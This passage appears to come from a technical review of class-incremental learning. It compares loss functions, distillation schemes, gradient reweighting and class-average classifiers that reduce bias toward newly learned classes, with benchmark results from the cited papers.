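A different loss can prevent much of the imbalance, though it usually lowers accuracy on the new classes somewhat. Under ordinary cross-entropy, every image of a new class lowers the logits of all old classes. Several methods weaken or remove this effect during training, which leaves less imbalance for weight aligning or BiC to correct afterwards. But the same effect also trains the network to tell old classes from new ones, so a loss without it needs another source of that information.

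### Leaving classes out of the softmax

The simplest change is to limit the softmax denominator to the classes that occur in the current batch:

−log [ exp(o_y) / Σ exp(o_j) ], summed over the classes j in the batch

In what Lesort and colleagues call group masking, a class outside the batch gets a gradient of zero, so its weight vector and bias term don't change. Without replay, old classes never occur in a batch, so training on new classes doesn't push the old classes' weights and bias terms down.

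With replay, the effect depends on the batch size. In the last step of the running example, a random batch of 128 images contains a given old class only 23% of the time, so most batches don't push that class's score down. When the class does appear, it makes up about 0.9% of the batch, compared with 4.2% for a new class. In a model with only bias terms, the gap between new and old classes would settle at about 1.5, half of what ordinary cross-entropy produces. In batches of eight, where a class rarely appears more than once, the gap would be only about 0.1.

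Ahn and colleagues remove the pushes between old and new classes at any batch size. Their method, SS-IL, uses two separate softmaxes:

- for an image of an old class, −log [ exp(o_y) / Σ exp(o_j) ], summed over the old classes
- for an image of a new class, −log [ exp(o_y) / Σ exp(o_j) ], summed over the new classes

A monkey image then has no direct effect on the weights for "bird", although it still changes the features that both classes share.

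Lesort's group also tried single masking, a stricter rule that updates only the weight vector and bias term of the image's own class. With frozen features, this helped on streams of new classes, and the cosine layer gained the most. On shuffled CORe50 data, it lowered the linear layer's accuracy from 76.3% to 27.3% but raised the cosine layer's from 53.9% to 63.4%. Under this rule, a weight vector moves only towards the features of its own class. In a cosine layer, it probably ends up pointing near the class average, which makes a workable classifier. In a linear layer, the vectors can keep growing in directions that all classes share, and nothing keeps their logits comparable.

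### The comparison that goes missing

Separate softmaxes never compare an old class with a new one. Adding the same number to all the new-class logits therefore leaves the loss unchanged, even if this moves many test images from old classes to new ones. For example, suppose "bird" is an old class and "monkey" a new one. A bird image with a logit of 5 for "monkey", 4 for "bird" and much lower logits for the other old classes has a loss near zero, but the network misclassifies it as a monkey.

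In *Essentials for Class Incremental Learning* (2021), a separate softmax for the new classes did not teach the network to tell them from old ones or fully remove its preference for them. The method therefore adds a balanced comparison between old and new images and lowers the learning rate after the first step, which evens out the weights further. A separate softmax may also harm the features, as a loss that compared classes only within the same step did in an experiment by Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues.

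SS-IL supports the old classes in two ways, without restoring the comparison. Each batch combines 128 new images with a fixed number of exemplars (16, 32 or 64, depending on the number of steps). Distillation works separately within the classes of each earlier step, so the previous network's preference for its newest classes does not carry over. Ahn's group tested the method on ImageNet in ten steps, and the table gives average accuracy in percent.

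| Method | 5,000 exemplars | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with exemplars | 38.1 | 45.8 | 53.5 |
| IL2M | 41.9 | 48.4 | 55.3 |
| End-to-End Incremental Learning | 55.2 | 55.6 | 56.0 |
| BiC | 51.3 | 56.4 | 60.5 |
| SS-IL | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.2 |

SS-IL's lead is largest when memory is small, but much of it comes from the distillation. When all three methods used 20,000 exemplars and the same stepwise distillation, SS-IL's softmaxes and batches reached 65.3% accuracy, balanced fine-tuning 64.8% and a BiC-style correction 63.8%. Without any distillation, SS-IL's softmaxes and batches reached 59.3%, two points below balanced fine-tuning.

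Separating the softmaxes helped more than guaranteeing exemplars in each batch. With 10,000 exemplars, separate softmaxes and ordinary random batches were almost as accurate as the full method, though their predictions were less balanced. Guaranteeing exemplars in each batch while keeping the ordinary softmax was worse than making neither change, and it strongly biased predictions towards new classes. Perhaps the network saw the exemplars so often that it memorised them, after which they had little effect on training.

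SS-IL's advantage on ImageNet does not carry over to every benchmark. When He reran the methods on ordinary CIFAR-100 in 20 steps with 20 exemplars per class, SS-IL averaged 50.8% accuracy, weight aligning 51.3% and BiC 52.1%. When the first step held half the classes and ten more steps followed, SS-IL was ahead again, with 43.5% against 35.6% for weight aligning and 33.6% for BiC.

### How much replay the masked losses need

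Lesort and colleagues tested group masking with replay while the feature extractor kept training. They split CIFAR-10 into five steps, used an output layer with unit-length weight vectors, and stored 2,000 images per class. They varied the ratio of replayed images per old class to images per new class. At a ratio of 0.5, each new class supplied twice as many images as each old one. Group masking raised final accuracy and helped most when the ratio was low, so a network with masking needs less replay and less computation. The batches held only eight images, and at that size leaving out absent classes should remove most of the imbalance.

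*Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (Khawand and Colliaux, 2026) reports a newer test in which the network sees each new image only once, in batches of ten. The test splits CIFAR-100 into 20 steps of five classes and CORe50 into nine steps. The table shows accuracy after the last step, in percent, for plain replay with three memory sizes, averaged over ten runs.

| Loss or correction | CIFAR-100: 1,000 / 5,000 / 10,000 exemplars | CORe50: 1,000 / 5,000 / 10,000 exemplars |
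|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 11.1 / 21.4 / 21.8 | 23.4 / 27.2 / 28.9 |
| Only classes in the batch | 17.0 / 21.2 / 22.5 | 22.4 / 25.5 / 25.6 |
| Separate softmaxes | 16.9 / 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.4 / 25.3 / 25.2 |
| Balanced fine-tuning | 14.6 / 31.2 / 36.8 | 24.4 / 30.3 / 32.4 |

Both modified losses raise accuracy by nearly six points on CIFAR-100 with the smallest memory, but by less with the larger ones. On CORe50 they lower accuracy, and the drop gets larger as the memory grows. This fits Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues' finding that comparing classes across steps helps only when there are enough exemplars. Balanced fine-tuning does better than both losses in five of the six cases.

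The same experiments show roughly how much accuracy on new classes is lost with the modified losses. Averaged over three datasets, three replay methods and all memory sizes, separate softmaxes cut forgetting (the fall from a group's best accuracy to its final one) from 33.1 to 13.8 points, but raised final accuracy only from 15.9% to 18.8%. Forgetting plus final accuracy is approximately the best accuracy the network reached on a group, which was 49% with ordinary cross-entropy and 33% with separate softmaxes. So most of the reduction in forgetting came from learning the new classes less well. The loss over classes in the batch gives almost the same figures.

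This drawback may come partly from slow learning in a single pass over the data. Khawand and Colliaux also trained with natural gradient descent, an optimiser that takes the curvature of the model's output distribution into account and converges faster. It raised average accuracy by 4.1 points with separate softmaxes, but by only 1.0 point with ordinary cross-entropy.

### Distillation that includes the new classes

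Ordinary distillation does not limit the new classes' scores. Gao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining Fairness in Logit-based Knowledge Distillation for Class-Incremental Learning*, first tried adding the new classes to the new network's softmax in the distillation loss. The targets were still the previous network's probabilities, which cover only the old classes and sum to one. The loss is therefore lowest when the network gives the new classes zero probability, even on their own images. In a five-step test on CIFAR-100 without exemplars, the network kept almost all of its accuracy on the first group of classes, but its accuracy on the second group stayed at zero.

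Gao's group then standardised the logits before comparing them:

z_c = (o_c − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logits for that image, taken over the old classes in the previous network and over all classes in the new one. Shifting or stretching all the logits of an image leaves z unchanged. The new network therefore only has to reproduce the relative pattern of the old classes' logits, not their exact size, which gives it more freedom to fit new classes. In the paper's formula, the softmax over z still includes the new classes. The resulting gradient pushes the standardised logits of old classes up and those of new classes down by equal total amounts, which counteracts cross-entropy.

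The paper's pseudocode standardises over all classes, then takes the softmax over the old classes only. New classes then affect the loss only through μ and σ, so the loss restrains them less directly. It is unclear from the paper which version produced its results.

A second loss compares images instead of classes. For each old class, it standardises the class's logits over the images in a batch and trains the new network to preserve how strongly each image resembles the class. This is meant to stop distillation from favouring an old class when the previous network assigns many new images to it.

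Gao's group plotted the weight norms after the second step, without any later correction. With ordinary distillation, the new classes had clearly longer weight vectors. With the first loss, the average norms of old and new classes were much closer, and with both losses they nearly coincided. The plot covers a single step, and the effect on accuracy varies. The table shows last-step accuracy on CIFAR-100 in percent, before and after adding both losses.

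| Method | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation without exemplars | 37.6 / 46.1 | 21.7 / 22.8 |
| Plain replay | 48.5 / 53.7 | 43.8 / 47.5 |
| BiC | 48.2 / 58.3 | 40.2 / 48.2 |
| Weight aligning | 53.9 / 56.8 | 48.2 / 53.0 |

The new losses do not seem to remove the whole imbalance, because aligning the weights afterwards still helps. Weight aligning is 3.1 and 5.6 points ahead of replay when both use the new losses. The gains on ImageNet-100 were also much smaller, averaging between one and two points when all steps had the same number of classes, and weight aligning lost 1.5 points there in the five-step run.

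The results also depend on the batch size, because the second loss compares images within a batch. Doubling the batch from 128 to 256 images raised last-step accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 26.4% to 51.7% when the model trained without exemplars and learned half of the classes in the first step and the rest over five more.

### When classes within a step differ in size

So far, all new classes have had the same number of images, but on long-tailed streams one new class may have 500 images and another five, while an old class has 20 exemplars. A correction that scales all new classes by one ratio would also shrink the five-image class's weight vector, which may already be too short. Separate softmaxes do not correct the imbalance within a step either, because images from the large new classes still push down the scores of the small ones.

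He's gradient reweighting handles the two imbalances separately. For each class c it keeps a running total Φ_c of the lengths of the gradients on that class's weight vector. It then multiplies each new gradient by

α_c = (smallest Φ in the group) / Φ_c

If three new classes have totals of 10, 5 and 1, their gradients are multiplied by 0.1, 0.2 and 1. The old classes form a separate group. A further multiplier, based on the average total of each group, then scales down the gradients of the group with the larger average, usually the new classes.

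Fully balancing old and new classes may leave the new ones underfitted, because they start from random weights while the old ones build on earlier training. To prevent this, He includes a factor exp(−γ·r), where r is the old data's share of all data so far. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, average accuracy rose from 37.2% at γ = 0 to 39.5% at γ = 1.5, then fell to 37.5% at γ = 10. He attributes the low accuracy at γ = 0 to underfitted new classes, but the factor as printed makes the new classes' updates smaller, which does not match this explanation.

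Multiplying a class's gradient by a positive number changes how fast its weights move, but not where the gradient is zero. With long enough training and no weight decay, the weights could therefore still settle where ordinary cross-entropy would take them. He also changes the loss itself, by adding the logarithm of each class's share π_c to its logit during training:

p_c = π_c exp(o_c) / Σ_j π_j exp(o_j)

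This applies the log-frequency correction during training. The offset already accounts for how common each class is, so the network does not have to learn it, and at test time the classifier uses the logits o_c without the offset. After the first step, He's method caps the image counts behind π_c at the number of exemplars per class. With 20 exemplars, every class with at least 20 images gets the same offset. The offset therefore corrects for the rarest classes, and the gradient multipliers have to correct most of the gap between old and new classes.

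The last component of He's method gives more weight in the distillation loss to classes that have lost more training images. Common classes lose more images when a step ends, and He found that they also forget more. In one comparison, a class with 1,017 training images lost more accuracy in later steps than one with 33. On long-tailed ImageNet-100 with half the classes learned in the first step, this weighting and the separate treatment of old and new classes together raised average accuracy by three to four points over a version that reweighted all classes jointly and used ordinary distillation.

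### A second branch for the old classes

*Dynamic Residual Classifier for Class Incremental Learning* (Chen and Chang, 2023) changes the network's layers as well as the loss. It inserts two small linear layers, called branches, between the feature extractor and the output layer. One is frozen and keeps what earlier steps learned, and the other trains on the current step. Both feed the same output layer, and the network averages the two sets of logits.

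After each step, the method merges the two branches by averaging their weights, so the network does not grow. Because the branches are linear, the merged branch gives exactly the same old-class logits as the two did together, as long as the features and the output layer are unchanged. Part of the loss trains the frozen branch's logits on exemplars alone, with a softmax over the old classes only, much as in SS-IL. Other parts compare all classes, so the network is still trained to separate old classes from new ones.

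The full procedure first trains a copy of the network on the new classes alone, then combines it with the previous network through distillation. Chen and Chang compared several corrections within this procedure, using ten steps and 2,000 exemplars. The table shows last-step accuracy in percent.

| Correction | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.84 | 58.76 |
| Balanced fine-tuning | 55.19 | 59.96 |
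| Weight aligning | 56.23 | 62.14 |
| Two branches | 60.92 | 69.88 |
| Two branches and a log-frequency offset in the loss | 62.04 | 70.41 |

The branches gain six to eleven points, several times the gain from weight aligning, while the offset adds about one point or less. Two-branch designs are still in use. *Topology-aware Knowledge Preservation for Class-Incremental Learning* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines one with a sampler that favours classes with few images and with weights that change during training.

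He compared these approaches on long-tailed datasets in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. The classes arrived in random order in ten equal steps, with up to 20 exemplars per class. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-IL | 26.07 | 30.38 | 16.86 |
| Weight aligning | 27.63 | 32.58 | 16.58 |
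| BiC | 28.89 | 33.31 | 16.94 |
| Hou's method with Liu's scaling factors | 31.09 | 39.87 | 27.65 |
| Dynamic Residual Classifier | 32.67 | 40.01 | 26.93 |
| Gradient reweighting | 35.66 | 45.12 | 29.05 |

The three methods that treat all new classes as one group do worst on every dataset. Weight norms after the ten steps on ImageNet-100 suggest why, since BiC and weight aligning evened out the differences between steps but not those within a step, whereas gradient reweighting reduced both. Gradient reweighting has a smaller lead when half the classes are learned first. On CIFAR-100 with five further steps, it reached 40.18%, about the same as the 40.26% for FOSTER combined with Liu's scaling factors. FOSTER enlarges the network and then compresses it.

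Two papers report very different results for the Dynamic Residual Classifier. On long-tailed CIFAR-100 with the largest classes first and five further steps, Chen and Chang report 53.1% and He reports 42.1%. Their results for Hou's method with Liu's scaling factors are within a point of each other, at 45.9% and 45.1%, so the benchmark itself is unlikely to be the cause. Chen and Chang used AutoAugment, a strong form of data augmentation, in their main experiments and He did not, which may account for part of the difference.

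## Does weight size still explain the bias in pretrained models?

Weight size explains the bias less well in pretrained models, and in some not at all. Most recent methods start from a large network that has learned general features from other data, and train all or a small part of it on each group of new classes. These networks still predict the newest classes too often. But in the clearest measurements, which come from language models, new classes did not tend to have longer weight vectors, so weight aligning would have had little to correct.

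### Biased predictions without longer weights

In *Learn or Recall?*, Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023) trained language models on sequences of classification tasks. One sequence split CLINC150, a dataset of short user requests sorted into 150 intents, into 15 tasks of ten intents each. With ordinary fine-tuning and no stored examples, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 10%.

Zheng's group then ran the same kind of test as Wu's group, freezing the language model and training a new output layer on the data of all 150 classes. With Pythia-410m, a GPT-style model, this layer reached 91.1% accuracy both before and after the sequence. On FewRel, where the task is to name the relation between two things in a sentence, accuracy rose from 52.2% before the sequence to 77.4% after it. The test detected no loss in the features, so almost all of the lost accuracy came from the output layer. In the running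 example, which used a small image network trained from scratch, the output layer accounted for about two thirds of the loss.

Pretraining only partly explains why the features held up. Transformers, the type of network behind these language models, also kept high accuracy on the intent task when Zheng and colleagues started them from random weights and later retrained their output layers. Pretraining did help considerably on the harder relation task.

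The logits of new classes were much larger than those of old ones. Since the feature vectors had similar lengths and pointed in similar directions, Zheng's group reasoned that the gap had to come from either the weight norms or the angles between weight vectors and features. Their reasoning leaves out bias terms, but adding them to the retrained layers made no significant difference.

The norms did not explain the gap. In Pythia-410m, the average norm showed no trend from the first step's classes to the last, whether or not the language model was frozen. In BERT-large, the newer classes even had shorter weight vectors. Weight aligning would then risk strengthening the preference for new classes, as it would in Kim and Choi's few-shot setting.

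### Old weight vectors turn away

To test the other explanation, Zheng and colleagues measured how far the old weight vectors had turned relative to the features. They call this the moving distance and compute it as follows:

1. After step t, take the cosine between each weight vector of that step's classes and the average feature vector of every class in the whole sequence.
2. After k further steps, compute the same cosines again.
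3. Average the absolute differences between the two sets.

The distance is zero if the output layer still relates to the features as it did when it learned a class. The distance was large in the fine-tuned output layers and stayed small in the retrained ones. The fine-tuned layers showed an even larger distance when the language model was frozen. Freezing the model fixes the features, so the whole change must come from the weight vectors.

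The measurements also suggest how a vector can lose its class without getting shorter. Zheng's group found that the features lie in a narrow cone and that the weight vectors of retrained output layers are almost at right angles to them. Each push from a new-class image therefore moves an old weight vector in nearly the same direction, and that direction is almost perpendicular to the vector itself. If u is a unit vector along the cone and the pushes add up to a length a, the squared norm becomes

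‖w − a·u‖² = ‖w‖² − 2a(w·u) + a² ≈ ‖w‖² + a²

because w·u is close to zero. The vector gets slightly longer while its logit falls on every image.

In an invented example, all weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to u, and the feature vectors have length 10. Training pushes an old class's vector by 0.3 away from u and a new class's vector by 0.3 towards it. Both norms become 1.04, so weight aligning computes a factor of one and changes nothing. But on every image, the old class's logit has dropped by about 3 and the new class's has risen by about 3. If an image fits both classes equally well, the network now gives the new class odds of about 400 to 1 over the old one.

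If this account is right, stopping the pushes should remove much of the bias. *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025) describes such a test in streams where earlier classes can reappear. When cross-entropy updated the output weights of all classes, accuracy collapsed for plain fine-tuning and methods that penalise changes to important weights. Freezing the output weights of absent classes removed much of the recency bias.

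### Where length matters again

Zheng's group used these findings to build a method called SEQ*. It fine-tunes the language model briefly on the first step and then freezes it. After each step, it freezes the weights of the classes just learned. If no old data are available, it uses a cosine classifier. The table shows the last-step accuracy of Pythia-410m in percent, averaged over steps, with no stored examples. Banking77 contains customer questions to a bank, and TACRED is another relation dataset.

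| Output layer | CLINC150 | Banking77 | FewRel | TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, everything trains | 9.26 | 14.88 | 13.43 | 12.64 |
| Cosine, everything trains | 5.97 | 11.10 | 11.40 | 10.08 |
| Cosine, old class weights frozen | 64.28 | 44.93 | 33.48 | 28.90 |
| Linear, old class weights and language model frozen | 19.06 | 17.79 | 13.68 | 13.65 |
| Cosine, old class weights and language model frozen | 75.96 | 53.76 | 46.12 | 36.55 |

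(The paper also gives 12.26% for the first CLINC150 figure, which does not affect the comparison.)

While the old vectors could still change direction, the cosine layer, which ignores the vectors' lengths, was slightly less accurate than the linear layer on all four datasets. Once the old vectors were frozen, the choice of layer changed accuracy by up to 57 points. Zheng and colleagues explain that with everything else fixed, only the norms of the new vectors can still bias the predictions. The two layers also train differently, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of length alone. Still, it suggests that weight size can cause bias again once a method has removed the larger cause.

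Creating the output units for all future classes in the first step raised SEQ* further, to 84.51% on CLINC150, but this requires knowing in advance how many classes will arrive. SEQ* does less well when classes from different steps overlap. In a set of news and web topics, "Sci/Tech" and "Computers & Internet" arrive in different steps, and a method that freezes old weights cannot adjust the weights of both classes to separate them.

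The cosine layer did worse than the linear layer in named entity recognition, where a model labels each word as part of, for example, a person's name or as "other". With frozen BERT-base and frozen old weights, the linear layer scored 66.99 and the cosine layer 29.12 on OntoNotes5, a collection of annotated texts. These are macro-F1 scores, which average a combination of precision and recall over the classes. The "other" words recur in every step and act as stored old examples. Zheng's group suspect that the cosine layer keeps the model from learning how common each class is, knowledge that helps when the test data are imbalanced too.

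### The optimiser

Pretraining may not be the only reason the norms show no trend. Zheng and colleagues trained with AdamW, a variant of the optimiser Adam, whereas small image networks are usually trained using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Adam divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. A weight that rarely receives a large gradient can therefore change about as much as one that often does, so the length of a class's weight vector depends less on its image count.

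Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, compared Adam with SGD plus momentum. They trained a ResNet-32 five times with each optimiser on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. With SGD, the weight norms were strongly correlated with class size. With Adam, they were either unrelated to class size or larger for rarer classes. The average error per class was similar with both optimisers, so the imbalance remained under Adam but could not be detected from the norms.

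Menon and colleagues conclude that dividing each logit by its class's weight norm does not correct class imbalance in networks trained with Adam. The same concern applies to weight aligning, which computes its scaling factor from the weight norms. Many methods for pretrained models use Adam. In *STABLE*, Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026) compared six such methods on image classification, and all six used Adam or AdamW. The log-frequency offset avoids this weakness because it uses class counts instead of norms.

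Scaling the logits by class counts is another option, but as Menon and colleagues point out, multiplying by a positive factor cannot lift a rare class's negative logit above another class's positive one. In the invented example above, the old class's logit is about −3 and the new one's is about 3, so scaling cannot reverse their order, but subtracting more than about 6 from the new class's logit can.

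This evidence comes from networks trained from scratch on a long-tailed dataset, with all classes present from the start. It shows that the optimiser can remove the link between class size and weight norm, but not that it did so in the language models. Settling that would require running the same class-incremental sequence on a pretrained model with both optimisers.

### Weight Balancing Replay

One method for pretrained models does start from an imbalance between old and new weights. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Replay for Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-trained Models*, call it Weight Balancing Replay. They freeze a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) pretrained on ImageNet and train only the output layer, as follows:

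1. After learning a class, store the average feature vector of its images.
2. In later steps, train on a batch of 16 new images, and limit ("clip") the size of the gradient they produce.
3. Train on the stored vectors as well, without a limit, before moving to the next batch.

The stored vectors let every old class influence training throughout, and clipping keeps the new images from outweighing that influence. For CIFAR-100 in 20 steps, the method stores 95 vectors of 768 numbers each by the end, about as many numbers as in 24 of the dataset's images.

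Yin's group report results relative to SimpleCIL, a baseline that involves no training. It uses each class's average feature vector as that class's weight vector, and classifies an image by the angle between its feature vector and each weight vector. The table shows the difference from SimpleCIL in last-step accuracy on CIFAR-100, in percentage points.

| Training of the output layer | 20 steps of 5 classes | 10 steps of 10 classes |
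|---|---|---|
| New-class gradients clipped | +3.91 | +4.37 |
| No clipping | −5.29 | −5.59 |
| Momentum of 0.9 | −35.8 | −31.25 |

With clipping, the method does about as well as methods that add trainable modules to the network, and it takes 3 passes through the data instead of 20. Yin and colleagues also found that when the settings were well balanced, accuracy on each step's new classes no longer rose towards 100%, as one would expect if the output layer had stopped favouring those classes.

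They argue that momentum causes the collapse by upsetting the balance, since the clipping limits were designed for the raw gradients. But momentum of 0.9 also makes each update effectively ten times larger, and in a small test on handwritten digits, a tenfold higher learning rate lowered the method's accuracy by about nine points. Momentum may therefore have hurt accuracy simply by making the updates too large.

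The results show that the balance between old and new gradients matters in a pretrained model. Yin's group report no weight norms for that model, though, so it is unclear whether the new classes had longer weight vectors. Clipping limits both how much the new images lengthen the new vectors and how far they turn the old ones, so it would work whether the bias came from the length of the new vectors or the direction of the old ones.

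It also depends on frozen features. In the digit experiments, which used no pretrained network, last-step accuracy without clipping was 74.9% with no hidden layer, 67.7% with one and 61.6% with two. The stored vectors are inputs to the first layer, and their influence weakens in deeper layers.

### Replacing the output layer with class averages

If the output layer is the main source of the bias, one can leave it out at test time. iCaRL's nearest-mean classifier does this, and in Hou's test it scored about seven points higher than the output layer of the same network.

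The nearest-mean classifier is itself a linear output layer whose weights come from a formula instead of from training. The squared distance between a feature vector φ(x) and a class average μ_c is

‖φ(x) − μ_c‖² = ‖φ(x)‖² − 2μ_c·φ(x) + ‖μ_c‖²

The first term is the same for every class, so the closest class is the one with the highest value of

μ_c·φ(x) − ½‖μ_c‖²

This is a logit with weight vector μ_c and bias term −½‖μ_c‖². A longer vector comes with a lower bias term, so length alone gives a class no general advantage. Adding a class leaves the vectors of all other classes unchanged, because each vector depends only on images of its own class.

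Pretrained features often need an additional correction. Zheng's group compared four ways of classifying with a frozen language model. Plain class averages did worst, class averages compared by angle did better, and a linear layer retrained on all the data did best. They attribute the poor result of plain averages to the narrow cone, which makes all the averages point in nearly the same direction.

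Li and colleagues use a version that removes this shared direction. It subtracts the overall mean μ from both the image's features and the class average, rescales them with the covariance matrix Σ, and compares the results by angle:

score of class c = cos( Σ^(−1/2)(φ(x) − μ), Σ^(−1/2)(μ_c − μ) )

The rescaling, called whitening, reduces the influence of directions in which the features vary a lot. The method needs only the averages, the covariance and the image counts, which it updates in one pass over each step's data, so it stores no images.

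Li's group tested this classifier on three methods that adapt a pretrained vision transformer. L2P and DualPrompt learn extra input vectors, called prompts, and InfLoRA learns small updates to the network's weights. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The table shows last-step accuracy in percent, averaged over steps of two classes each.

| Stream | Method | Linear output layer | Whitened class averages |
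|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, 100 steps | L2P | 34.43 | 68.60 |
| | DualPrompt | 27.44 | 70.39 |
| | InfLoRA | 38.90 | 72.54 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 steps | L2P | 63.72 | 85.32 |
| | DualPrompt | 68.63 | 86.25 |
| | InfLoRA | 58.13 | 84.93 |

The class averages gain 34 to 43 points on the longer stream and 18 to 27 on the shorter one. Li and colleagues see this as consistent with a recency bias that grows with the number of steps, although the two streams also use different images. The comparison replaces the whole output layer, so it does not show whether the weights' lengths or their directions caused the loss.

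A trained output layer can still do better than class averages when its training is balanced. Weight Balancing Replay beats SimpleCIL's class averages on frozen features, and the output layer of Hou's full method also did slightly better than the nearest-mean rule. Class averages are a strong default for a learner without old data, but they do not use all the information in the features.

*SPARS* goes further by describing the spread of each class as well as its average. Linear discriminant analysis assumes that all classes have the same covariance matrix, which gives straight boundaries between them. Quadratic discriminant analysis estimates a separate matrix Σ_c for each class and assigns the score

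−½ ln|Σ_c| − ½(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c) + ln π_c

where π_c is the class's share of the images. The boundaries are then curved. With a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and without stored images, the quadratic version had a higher average accuracy than the linear one on CIFAR-10, by 17.75 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, it led by about 8 points from the third step on.

*SPARS* presents this as evidence that much of the lost accuracy comes from the classifier and not the features. However, the test compares two statistical classifiers with each other, not with the trained output layer. The separate matrices also take a lot of storage. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so each class needs about 131,000 numbers, and the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet need 26 million, more than twice the number of weights in the network. Each of those classes has only 500 training images, too few to estimate an invertible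 512 × 512 matrix without further adjustment.

### When the features drift

Classifying by class averages protects against changes in the output layer but not against feature drift. iCaRL keeps exemplars, so it can recompute its averages with the current network, although a few exemplars may represent their class badly. Methods without stored images keep the average they computed when the class was new, which becomes inaccurate if later training moves the features.

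Li and colleagues show how severe this can be. They adapted a pretrained vision transformer with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. All runs used whitened class averages. ImageNet-A-100 contains natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong, drawn from 100 classes. The table gives accuracy after the last step, in percent.

| Training | ImageNet-R, 100 steps | CIFAR-100, 50 steps | ImageNet-A-100, 50 steps |
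|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA with Adam | 0.66 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| LoRA with STABLE | 73.12 | 88.77 | 62.34 |
| LoRA, trained on all classes at once | 79.85 | 92.32 | 72.68 |

With plain Adam, accuracy ends close to chance, which is 0.5% on ImageNet-R and 1% on the other two datasets. The classifier has no output weights that training could shift, so the cause must be the features. The number of steps matters a lot. With only ten steps on ImageNet-R and a different pretrained model, LoRA with Adam still reached 64.34%.

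STABLE is an optimiser that limits how far the trained parameters move from their values at the end of the previous step. It sets a distance budget during the first step. Whenever the parameters exceed the budget, it strengthens a penalty that pulls them back, and it relaxes the penalty once they return. A constant penalty worked less well, and the strength that did best on ImageNet-A-100 (56.38%) reached only 38.84% on ImageNet-R.

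The limit on distance comes from a bound on how much the scores can change. Suppose that moving the parameters by a distance d changes the score of every class by at most C·d. The gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class then shrinks by at most 2C·d, so an image whose gap was larger than that keeps its prediction. This holds for classifiers that compute their scores from the features alone, because a trained output layer could change the scores separately. The proof treats the class averages as functions of the current network, but the published algorithm keeps averages from earlier versions of the network, so the bound describes the method only approximately.

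Whitened class averages also failed with some methods built on CLIP, a model that learns matching features for images and text. When Li's group replaced the methods' own classifiers with whitened averages on ImageNet-R in ten steps, accuracy fell from 80.41% to 48.09% for RAPF and from 76.80% to 54.20% for ENGINE. Two other CLIP methods, MindTheGap and MoE4CL, lost less than two points on ImageNet-R and gained 3 to 10 points on ImageNet-A-100.
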